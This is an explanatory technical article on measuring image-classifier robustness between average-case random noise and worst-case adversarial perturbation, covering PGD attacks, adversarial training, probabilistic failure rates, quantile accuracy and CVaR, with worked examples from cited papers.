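# Robustness measures between average-case noise and worst-case perturbation

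## What are the average-case and worst-case measures, and why look between them?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is its ability to keep giving the right label when the input changes slightly. Researchers have mostly tested average-case robustness, by adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the results, or worst-case robustness, by running an algorithm that searches for the most damaging small change to each input. Worst-case robustness is also called adversarial robustness. A smaller literature, most of it from 2018 onwards, proposes measures between the two, which give rare failures more weight than an average does without letting a single failure decide the score.

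### The two formulas

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $h$ the classifier. A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to the input, so that the classifier receives $x+\delta$. The loss $\ell(h(x+\delta),y)$ grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. Training needs a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. A cross-entropy loss of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about one half, and a loss of 18 to about one in 66 million.

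The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains all the changes that a test allows. For images it is often every change of at most 8/255 per pixel, which means eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation distribution $P$ gives the probabilities with which a test draws changes from that set. Average-case robustness is then the expected loss over random perturbations,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big],$$

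and worst-case robustness is the expected maximum,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average and $D$ for the distribution that the data come from, which in practice means a test set. (Clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right with no perturbation at all, is the ordinary score that both formulas build on.)

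Both formulas average over inputs, including the worst-case one. They differ only inside the brackets, where the input is fixed and the perturbation varies. A worst-case accuracy of 47% therefore means that for 53% of the test inputs, at least one perturbation in the set makes the classifier fail, not that 53% of perturbations cause errors. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a measure with no average, the highest loss on any input that could occur. Computing it would require searching the whole space of inputs, so the paper treats the second formula as a workable stand-in.

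Two networks with the same average-case accuracy can have very different worst-case accuracy. Suppose network A mislabels 5% of photographs under every perturbation in the set and always labels the rest correctly. Network B labels every photograph correctly under 95% of the perturbations and incorrectly under the other 5%. Both networks are right on 95% of all pairs of photograph and perturbation, so their average-case accuracy is 95%. Their worst-case accuracy is 95% for A and zero for B.

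The intermediate measures leave the outer average alone and change the inner one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, give a general form that in the present notation reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathcal{R}_{\delta\sim P}\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is any rule that turns the spread of losses around one input into a single number. They use the form for methods that train on random perturbations and keep attack-based training separate, but putting a maximum in place of $\mathcal{R}$ gives back the worst-case formula.

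The maximum depends only on which perturbations are in the set, but the other rules also depend on $P$, so whoever uses them has to decide how likely each perturbation is, and usually nobody knows. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) argue in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that $P$ should reflect the perturbations one wants protection against, and need not accurately model the noise a network will meet. They report that robustness to one distribution carried over well to others. A common default is the uniform distribution over the set, which is convenient but not based on evidence about real perturbations, such as those caused by camera faults.

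### Estimating the maximum with an attack

The average is easy to estimate by drawing perturbations and taking the mean. Wang and colleagues found that one draw per input is often enough, because the sampling errors cancel over a large data set.

The maximum has no such shortcut. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and nobody can try every combination of changes to them. Testers use the gradient instead, which gives for each pixel the direction in which a slight change raises the loss. The most popular attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set and repeats the update

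$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y))\big).$$

The sign term moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$, whichever way raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ then pulls back to the limit any pixel that has gone past it. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

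An attack gives the loss at one perturbation in the set. The true maximum may be higher, because the loss has many separate peaks and the attack's climb ends on one of them. This loss is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

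The size of the error depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist.

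For their own network the conjecture held up fairly well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which lowered the accuracy reported for a Mądry network only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Many other networks did much worse. Of the 49 non-random defences that Croce and Hein tested, all but one scored below their published figure, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One network's accuracy was 89.48% against one of the gradient attacks and 0.00% against all four together. These failures are partly due to rounding. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough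 to cause this, without changing any of its decisions.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns the attack into a source of training data. For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, swaps every image for its perturbed version while keeping the original label, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the swapped images. The next batch meets a fresh attack on the slightly changed network. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, the procedure aims at

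$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Lowering the loss at the attacked images may not lower the maximum loss. To argue that it does, Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient at a maximising point gives a downhill direction for the maximum itself. The theorem assumes smooth functions and exact maximisers, but neither condition holds for neural networks under PGD, so they ultimately rely on the observation that the attacked loss falls steadily during training.

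The procedure takes a lot of computation, since its seven attack steps add seven passes through the network to every update. The resulting network was also less accurate on clean images than the same architecture trained on unperturbed images, which reached 95.2%. The average-case counterpart adds one random perturbation to each image and trains as usual, without extra passes through the network.

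The ranking of networks produced by these procedures can depend on the test. In *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), Rice, Bair and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss of three CIFAR-10 networks under perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (slightly less than 8/255).

| How the network learned | Loss under random perturbations | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|
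| Unperturbed images | 0.453 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial training | 0.733 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three under random noise and by a wide margin the best under attack. These results measure loss rather than accuracy, and part of its 0.733 loss under noise probably reflects a network that is worse or less confident on clean images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, however, the adversarially trained network beat the ordinary one on both tests, and only the network trained on random perturbations did better than it under noise.

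### The case against each extreme

Rice and colleagues report the usual criticisms that worst-case robustness focuses "too much" on the worst case and that average-case robustness is "not robust enough". To illustrate the second criticism, suppose that, around one photograph, a network has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of perturbations and a loss of 20 on the remaining 1%. Its mean loss is 0.299. A second network with a loss of 0.3 everywhere has a slightly worse mean, although it gives the correct label a probability of about 74% under every perturbation. Choosing by the average would favor the first network, even though it gives the correct label almost no probability under 1% of perturbations.

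Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about averaging over inputs. A model with low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on any single input, and in very high-stakes uses one such failure may be too many. Training on random perturbations does not seem to fix this. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, trace the technique back to 1992 and judge that it does not make classifiers robust enough to small perturbations, which fits the 14.240 in the table. The geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions is a large part of the reason.

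If the bad region shrinks from 1% of perturbations to one in a billion, the mean falls to 0.1 but the maximum is still 20. Critics of the worst case object to this insensitivity. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) make this objection to formal verification, which tries to prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Once somebody finds a counterexample, the yes-or-no answer doesn't show how robust the network is. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. The network almost certainly can't be made perfectly robust, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe to deploy. They argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below that level.

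Wang and colleagues go further and say the worst-case score may be dangerous when perturbations are random. They imagine a network that reads medical scans from different hospitals, whose equipment adds different noise. One version is fully robust on 80% of scans but often errs under random noise on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is fully robust on far fewer scans. The first has the better worst-case score, but they would prefer the second. The percentages are invented, so the example shows that the two scores can disagree in a harmful way, but not how often this happens with real networks.

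The worst-case measure is not meaningful for Gaussian noise. Such noise has no upper limit on its size, so the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the original image, as Rice and colleagues point out. *PROVEN* (2018), a method for certifying networks, shows a practical benefit of allowing rare exceptions. When something is known about how the perturbations are distributed, a guarantee that holds with 99.99% probability can cover significantly larger perturbations than a guarantee without exceptions.

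Robey and colleagues argue that training on the worst-case objective tends to overcompensate for rare events because the objective treats all perturbations in the set alike. They cite evidence that harmful perturbations occupy regions of small volume. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) applies this idea by generating adversarial examples and giving the ones with the highest loss the least weight, so that extreme outliers have less influence on training.

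All of this assumes that perturbations arise roughly at random. An attacker who can run PGD follows gradients instead, and may need only twenty steps to reach a region that random noise would hit once in a billion tries. Wang and colleagues concede this, and offer their measure to complement the worst-case measure, not replace it.

### Older relatives and four families

Other fields faced the same problem earlier. Chance-constrained optimisation, which goes back to Charnes and colleagues in 1958, requires a constraint to hold with a stated probability rather than always. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed in the early 2000s, measures an algorithm's expected running time after its input is slightly and randomly perturbed. This helps explain why some algorithms run fast in practice even though their worst cases are very slow.

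Proposed inner rules $\mathcal{R}$ for classifiers fall into four families. The first family consists of probabilities, which measure how often a random perturbation causes an error, and quantiles, which give the loss that only a small fraction of perturbations exceed. Norms and exponential averages use every perturbation but give high losses more weight by raising the loss to a power or exponentiating it before averaging. Tail averages take the mean loss over only the worst few per cent of perturbations. Worst-of-$k$ tests draw $k$ random perturbations for each input and count a failure if any of them causes an error.

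## Why can a network survive random noise and still fail under a chosen perturbation?

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, and picks the label by its sign. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is flat and perpendicular to the weight vector $w$, so only the part of a perturbation along $w$ can change the label. In thousands of dimensions, a random perturbation has very little of its length along any one direction. This explains most of the gap between robustness to random noise and to chosen perturbations for a linear classifier, and a good part of it for real networks, whose boundaries are often nearly flat close to an image.

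### The linear case

A perturbation has Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ when the squared changes to all the pixel values add up to $\varepsilon^2$. An attacker who knows $w$ can point the whole perturbation along it, which moves the input by $\varepsilon$ towards the boundary.

A random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can be split into components along $d$ perpendicular directions, one of which is the direction of $w$. The squared components add up to $\varepsilon^2$ by Pythagoras' theorem. All directions are equally likely, so each squared component averages $\varepsilon^2/d$. The typical movement along $w$ is therefore $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, and half the time it is away from the boundary.

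A CIFAR-10 image has $d=3072$, and the square root of that is about 55.4. A typical random perturbation therefore moves the image along $w$ by 1.8% of the distance that an attacker gets from the same length. When $d$ is this large, the movement along $w$ follows a normal distribution almost exactly. If the boundary lies at distance $D$, the local failure probability (the chance that a random perturbation causes an error) is

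$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Suppose the boundary lies at $\varepsilon/10$. An attack succeeds with a tenth of its budget. A random perturbation has to go 5.54 standard deviations in the right direction, which happens about 1.5 times in 100 million. (The exact formula for a sphere gives 1.4.) A tester who tried 10,000 random perturbations on this image would have roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of seeing even one error.

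The $\sqrt d$ gap for linear classifiers goes back at least to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015). In its example with 2,500 dimensions, random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to cause errors 1% of the time. The formula above gives a ratio of 21.

Under a per-pixel limit, such as 8/255, the attacker shifts every pixel by the full limit, and the gap depends on how evenly the weights are spread across pixels. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, point out that the gap disappears for a classifier that uses only one pixel, because the problem is then one-dimensional. They prove that the gap is again of order $\sqrt d$ for weights that point in a random direction.

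### A tolerance is a smaller worst-case radius

Robey and colleagues count an input as robust if at most a fraction $\rho$ of the perturbations cause an error, and call $\rho$ the tolerance. In the linear model an input passes this test exactly when the boundary is at least

$$r(\rho)=\frac{z_\rho}{\sqrt d}\,\varepsilon$$

away, where $z_\rho=-\Phi^{-1}(\rho)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\rho$. A boundary at that distance is also what it takes to withstand every perturbation shorter than $r(\rho)$. The two requirements are therefore the same requirement. It makes no practical difference whether the perturbations come from the whole ball of radius $\varepsilon$ or only from its surface, because in 3,072 dimensions half of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of the radius.

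| Tolerance $\rho$ | Worst-case radius with the same effect |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.023\,\varepsilon$ |
| 1% | $0.042\,\varepsilon$ |
| one in a million | $0.086\,\varepsilon$ |
| one in a billion | $0.108\,\varepsilon$ |

These values come from the formula with $d=3072$ and do not appear in the cited papers. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to one in a million only doubles the radius. Reaching even $\varepsilon/2$ would require a tolerance below $10^{-190}$, which no sampling test could check.

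By the same arithmetic, if the limit is 8/255 per pixel and the weights point in a random direction, a tolerance of 1% is equivalent to full protection against changes of about a quarter of one brightness step. A tolerance of one in a million is equivalent to full protection against changes of half a step. This makes it less surprising that Robey and colleagues can prove that a fixed tolerance barely reduces clean accuracy in high dimensions.

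So in the linear model, a test with a tolerance gives no more information than a worst-case test at a smaller radius, and both rank networks in the same order. Any extra information that tolerances might give about real networks must come from the ways those networks' boundaries differ from a single flat plane.

### Attacks inside a random subspace

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies cases between a random direction and a freely chosen one. In its "semi-random" setting, a subspace of $m$ dimensions is drawn at random, and the attacker looks for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the label. With $m=1$ the attacker can only move along a random line, and with $m=d$ this is an ordinary worst-case attack.

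For a linear classifier, the part of $w$ inside the subspace is about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times as long as $w$. An attacker restricted to the subspace therefore needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the best unrestricted one. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only 10. For images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, $\sqrt d$ is about 400. Letting the attacker choose any direction in a random ten-dimensional subspace lowers the factor from about 400, for a single random direction, to about 126.

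Fawzi and colleagues extended the law to nonlinear classifiers on the condition that the boundary bends very little. They measured bending by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side without crossing it. The radius of this ball must be at least $5d/m$ times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image and a single random direction, that is more than 15,000 times the distance, which is a demanding condition for a neural network. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail to meet it, although the law might still hold for them.

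The experiments suggest that the prediction holds. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images per network, and divided the measured factor by the predicted one. The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces ranging from a quarter to a hundredth of the full dimension. Individual images varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 0.34 on MNIST, where a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight. The search method doesn't always find the shortest perturbation, so both distances used to compute each ratio may be somewhat too long. Fawzi and colleagues judged the bending of the boundaries too hard to measure in so many dimensions and drew two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries in these slices look nearly flat except at the corners where the boundaries of two different classes meet.

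Franceschi and colleagues replaced the condition on bending with a looser one, which requires only that the boundary near the image fit between two parallel planes. This allows the kinks that many networks have. They also tested the prediction more strictly, by fitting one constant on a linear classifier of handwritten digits and using it unchanged on VGG-19, a deep network trained on ImageNet, to predict how much random noise would change the label 1.5% of the time. The predictions were close for all the noise shapes they tried, on 200 images. They were less reliable when the noise fell only on nearly white pixels. Images with a lot of white could withstand more of this noise than the theory allowed, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background, which would make the noise no longer random relative to the boundary.

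### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The formula also works in the other direction, from failures under noise to the distance of the boundary. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. If a linear classifier errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, its nearest error lies at distance

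$$D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

This is the earlier formula with $\varepsilon=\sigma\sqrt d$, the typical length of the noise. In their example, a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ puts the nearest error 0.23 from the image. Noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

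Ford and colleagues then checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors and used PGD to look for the nearest error within a distance of 1. Most images fell close to the linear prediction, whether the network had trained on ordinary images or on noisy ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted, though the attack may again have missed closer ones. On one photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted the nearest such error at 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label reached "indri" at 0.024. They do not report how often random noise produced "indri", so it is unclear whether this error fits the formula.

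They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than we would expect from how networks perform in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require assuming strangely shaped boundaries.

Ford and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any classifier, whether or not its boundary is flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem about normal distributions, implies that if a network errs on a fraction $\mu<\tfrac12$ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape gives a larger median distance to an error at the same error rate. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already proved a similar result for points on a sphere, linking the error rate on a test set to the average distance to the nearest error.

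However, the bound applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. If a network errs only on the longest 1% of the noise vectors at $\sigma=0.1$, a typical noisy copy is about 0.16 from an error, within the bound of 0.23, but the clean image is 5.7 from the nearest error and very hard to attack. So the theorem alone doesn't show that clean images have adversarial examples nearby. That conclusion also depends on the measurements, which showed that real boundaries are nearly flat.

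The theorem implies that a network can keep noisy images far from errors only if its errors in noise are extremely rare. At $\sigma=0.6$, a median distance of 5 would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$. Training on noise does not come close to this rate. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of $\sigma=0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Across five networks, the measured median distances were close to the theoretical limit, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's gains came mainly from a lower error rate in noise.

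Ford and colleagues used this connection as a simple check on defences. Several published defences had looked strong only because gradient-based attacks could not get a usable gradient from them. None of these defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, a test that does not rely on gradients.

### Where the linear picture fails

Ford and colleagues themselves found one clear exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, a highly nonlinear rule that cancels small changes. Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network did beat an ordinary one under random perturbations, but those perturbations stayed within the attack's size limit, which may explain why the two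 results differ.

The connection also weakens for changes that don't resemble independent noise on each pixel. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, the ordinary network classified 85.7% correctly, the adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained on Gaussian noise 19.4%.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give a sharper counterexample in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They changed how much more strongly single units in a network respond to one class than to the others. Discouraging this selectivity raised one network's accuracy on corrupted images (blur, noise, fog and so on) from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption, but it also made the networks easier to attack. This couldn't happen with a single flat boundary, since moving the boundary away from the image would help against both corruption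 and attack.

A network with many classes has many boundaries around each image, so adding up the chances of crossing each one would count some noisy copies twice. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extended the linear formula to handle these overlaps and compared it with 10,000 random draws per image. The extended formula was accurate for small noise and less so for large noise. It stayed accurate over a wider range in networks trained with a penalty on steep gradients, which Han and colleagues attribute to those networks being more nearly linear around each image. This fits the idea that a flat boundary is a local approximation that gets worse with distance.

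Other work disputes the causes that these papers suggest. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups the argument from errors in noise with others that attribute adversarial examples to ordinary test error, and notes that in some problems adversarial examples exist even for classifiers with no test error. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) rejects high dimension as the cause, using a two-dimensional example to argue that adversarial examples appear whenever the boundary lies close to the data.

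An experiment in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) helps separate the two explanations. Enlarging MNIST digits adds dimensions without making the task harder, because a classifier could first shrink the digits back to their original size. Yet ordinarily trained networks became far easier to attack on the enlarged digits. The number of dimensions explains why random noise so rarely crosses a boundary that is already close, but doesn't by itself explain why training puts the boundary there.

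A good result under noise is weak evidence of safety against an attacker. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that in a broad class of problems, random noise rarely causes errors even though most inputs have adversarial examples, so testing with noise can miss the vulnerability. If 10,000 random perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image cause no error, a tester can be 95% confident that the local failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000. In the linear model, that bound implies only that the decision boundary is more than $0.062\,\varepsilon$ from the image.

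## How can robustness be defined as a probability or a quantile?

### The chance of failure around one input

The definition that Webb and colleagues give needs a perturbation distribution $P$ and a score $s$ that is zero or higher exactly when the network fails. For a classifier, $s$ can be the highest output score of any wrong class minus the output score of the right one. The local failure probability of an input $x$ is then

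$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[s(x+\delta)\ge 0\big].$$

A failure can be something other than a wrong label. One of their motivating examples is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft by choosing among five commands such as "hard left". Its failures are violations of ten safety properties, which correspond to events that cause collisions.

Because $p$ is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer, it can measure gradual changes in robustness. Webb and colleagues tracked it for 50 MNIST digits while training a network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

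A failure probability of zero does not prove that failures are impossible. As Webb and colleagues concede, failures may lie in a set with zero probability under $P$, where an attacker could still find them.

Webb and colleagues compared each perturbed prediction with the network's own original prediction. By that standard, a network that gives every photograph the same wrong label is perfectly robust. Wang and colleagues therefore compare with the correct label, and they average the result over the data to get one number for the whole network. (Papers still differ on whether to count inputs that the network gets wrong without any perturbation.)

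That average is average-case robustness with a loss of 0 or 1, and it doesn't distinguish failures spread across many inputs from failures concentrated on a few. A measure between the average case and the worst case has to transform $p$ before averaging.

### Pairs of nearby inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, do without a separate perturbation distribution. They draw both inputs from the data distribution $D$ and look only at pairs that happen to lie close together. A network is robust in their sense if

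$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big[\|f(x')-f(x)\|\le k\,\|x'-x\|\;\Big|\;\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\eta.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and $k$ limits how fast they may change. Two inputs are close if their distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and at most a fraction $\eta$ of close pairs may exceed the limit.

Mangal and colleagues wanted a robustness statement that covered the whole network, not just a few test inputs. The worst-case version would require the network to give any two close inputs the same label. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label could do this for all possible images, because a series of small changes can turn any image into any other.

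Their own condition is easier to meet, but it concerns smoothness, not correctness. A network that ignores its input meets it, and so does one that gives two close inputs different labels, as long as its output probabilities differ only slightly between them.

The definition is also hard to use on images. Two photographs drawn at random are almost never within 8/255 per pixel of each other, so a test set has practically no pairs to check. The tester needs a mathematical model of the distribution of images instead. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown in most cases and suggest using a standard one, so the tester still has to choose a distribution, which their definition seemed to avoid. They had not finished implementing their checking algorithm, so the paper has no results for real networks.

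### An upper bound that may fail on a few perturbations

Robey and colleagues start from the worst case and loosen it. The maximum loss around an input is the smallest number that no loss exceeds:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(h(x+\delta),y)=\min\{t:\ \ell(h(x+\delta),y)\le t\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\}.$$

The strict part of this is the word "every". Robey and colleagues let the bound fail on perturbations whose total probability is at most $\rho$, the tolerance:

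$$u(\rho)=\min\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta\sim P}[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)>u]\le\rho\}.$$

They call $u(\rho)$ the $\rho$-essential supremum. It is an upper quantile of the losses, known in finance as value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability at most $\rho$.

The photograph from the earlier example has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of perturbations and 20 on the other 1%. At a tolerance of 1%, the bound can exclude all the bad perturbations, so $u=0.1$. At 0.5%, it can exclude only half of them, so $u=20$. The size of the excluded losses doesn't affect $u$. If the loss on the bad 1% were 2,000, $u$ would still be 0.1 at a tolerance of 1%.

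Even $u(0)$ can be lower than the maximum, because it ignores perturbations that have zero probability. $u(\tfrac12)$ is the median loss, which equals the mean when the distribution of losses is symmetric. A symmetric perturbation distribution, such as the uniform or the Gaussian, doesn't guarantee this, although Robey and colleagues say it does. In the example, the median is 0.1 and the mean is 0.299, whatever the shape of $P$. This doesn't matter for tolerances close to zero, which are their main concern.

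With a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $u(\rho)$ can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 exactly when errors have a total probability of at most $\rho$, in other words when $p(x)\le\rho$. Averaging over the test set and subtracting from 1 gives the quantile accuracy,

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[p(x)\le\rho\big],$$

the share of inputs whose local failure probability is within the tolerance.

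A new pair of networks shows how this differs from the average. Network A fails on 1% of the perturbations around every input. Network B fails on all perturbations around 1% of the inputs and on none around the rest.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| ProbAcc at $\rho=1\%$ | 100% | 99% |
| ProbAcc at $\rho=0.5\%$ | 0% | 99% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 99% |

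Network A's ProbAcc falls from 100% to zero when the tolerance $\rho$ is halved. Real networks have inputs with many different failure probabilities, so their scores fall more gradually, but a single value of ProbAcc can still mislead, and it is safer to report the whole curve. The area under that curve from $\rho = 0$ to $\rho = 1$ equals the average-case accuracy, which is 99% for both A and B.

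Robey and colleagues measured several points on the curve for CIFAR-10 networks, using uniform perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case accuracy | 91.31% | 84.15% |
| ProbAcc at $\rho=10\%$ | 86.35% | 83.18% |
| ProbAcc at $\rho=5\%$ | 84.20% | 82.90% |
| ProbAcc at $\rho=1\%$ | 79.17% | 82.32% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 1.25% | 47.07% |

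The ordinary network is ahead at a tolerance of 5% and behind at 1%. A tester might plausibly choose either tolerance, and the choice changes which network looks better. The adversarially trained network loses less than one percentage point as the tolerance falls from 10% to 1%, so few of its inputs have failure probabilities in that range.

### The average beyond the quantile

The quantile's indifference to the size of the losses beyond it is a known weakness in finance too, and the usual replacement there is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. If no two perturbations have exactly the same loss, this is

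$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\;\big|\;\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\ge u(\rho)\big].$$

With ties, one counts just enough of the tied perturbations to make up the fraction $\rho$. (Robey and colleagues label CVaR by $1-\rho$, so their $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ is the average over the worst 5%.)

CVaR is never lower than the quantile, because every loss it averages is at least $u(\rho)$. For the photograph above and $\rho=5\%$, the worst 5% consists of the 1% with a loss of 20 and another 4% with a loss of 0.1, so CVaR is 4.08, while the quantile is 0.1. CVaR also connects the average case to the worst case, since it equals the mean at $\rho=100\%$ and approaches the essential supremum as $\rho$ goes to zero.

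CVaR also has the advantage of being convex, so the CVaR of the average of two loss profiles is never higher than the average of their CVaRs. The quantile lacks this property. Suppose one profile has a loss of 1 on 1% of perturbations, the other has a loss of 1 on a different 1%, and both are zero elsewhere. At a tolerance of 1%, both quantiles are zero. The average profile has a loss of 0.5 on 2% of perturbations, so its quantile is 0.5. Robey and colleagues cite a theorem that CVaR is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile, and they train with CVaR in place of the quantile.

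With a loss of 0 or 1, the two measures differ only in what they do with the local failure probability. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) gives both forms. Under the quantile an input costs 1 if $p>\rho$ and nothing otherwise. Under CVaR it costs

$$\min\{p/\rho,\,1\},$$

which rises steadily up to the tolerance and then stays flat. The paper's proofs that an optimal classifier exists require a concave function of $p$, so they cover CVaR but not the quantile's hard threshold.

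This difference changes which of networks A and B scores better. At a tolerance of 2%, A passes the quantile test on every input, but its CVaR is 0.5 because half of the worst 2% of perturbations cause errors. B's CVaR, averaged over inputs, is 0.01. CVaR favors B at every $\rho$ below 100%. Among networks with the same average error rate, it gives the best score to one that concentrates its failures on as few inputs as possible. Whether that is desirable depends on the use, since B always mislabels the photographs in its failing 1%, while A occasionally mislabels everyone's.

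### Who chooses the distribution?

All of these numbers depend strongly on $P$. Suppose a classifier with a flat boundary errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image under Gaussian noise. The boundary is then 2.33 standard deviations away. If the real noise is half as strong, the same boundary is 4.65 standard deviations away and the failure probability is about 1.6 in a million, so misjudging the noise level by a factor of two can make the estimated failure probability wrong by a factor of 6,000.

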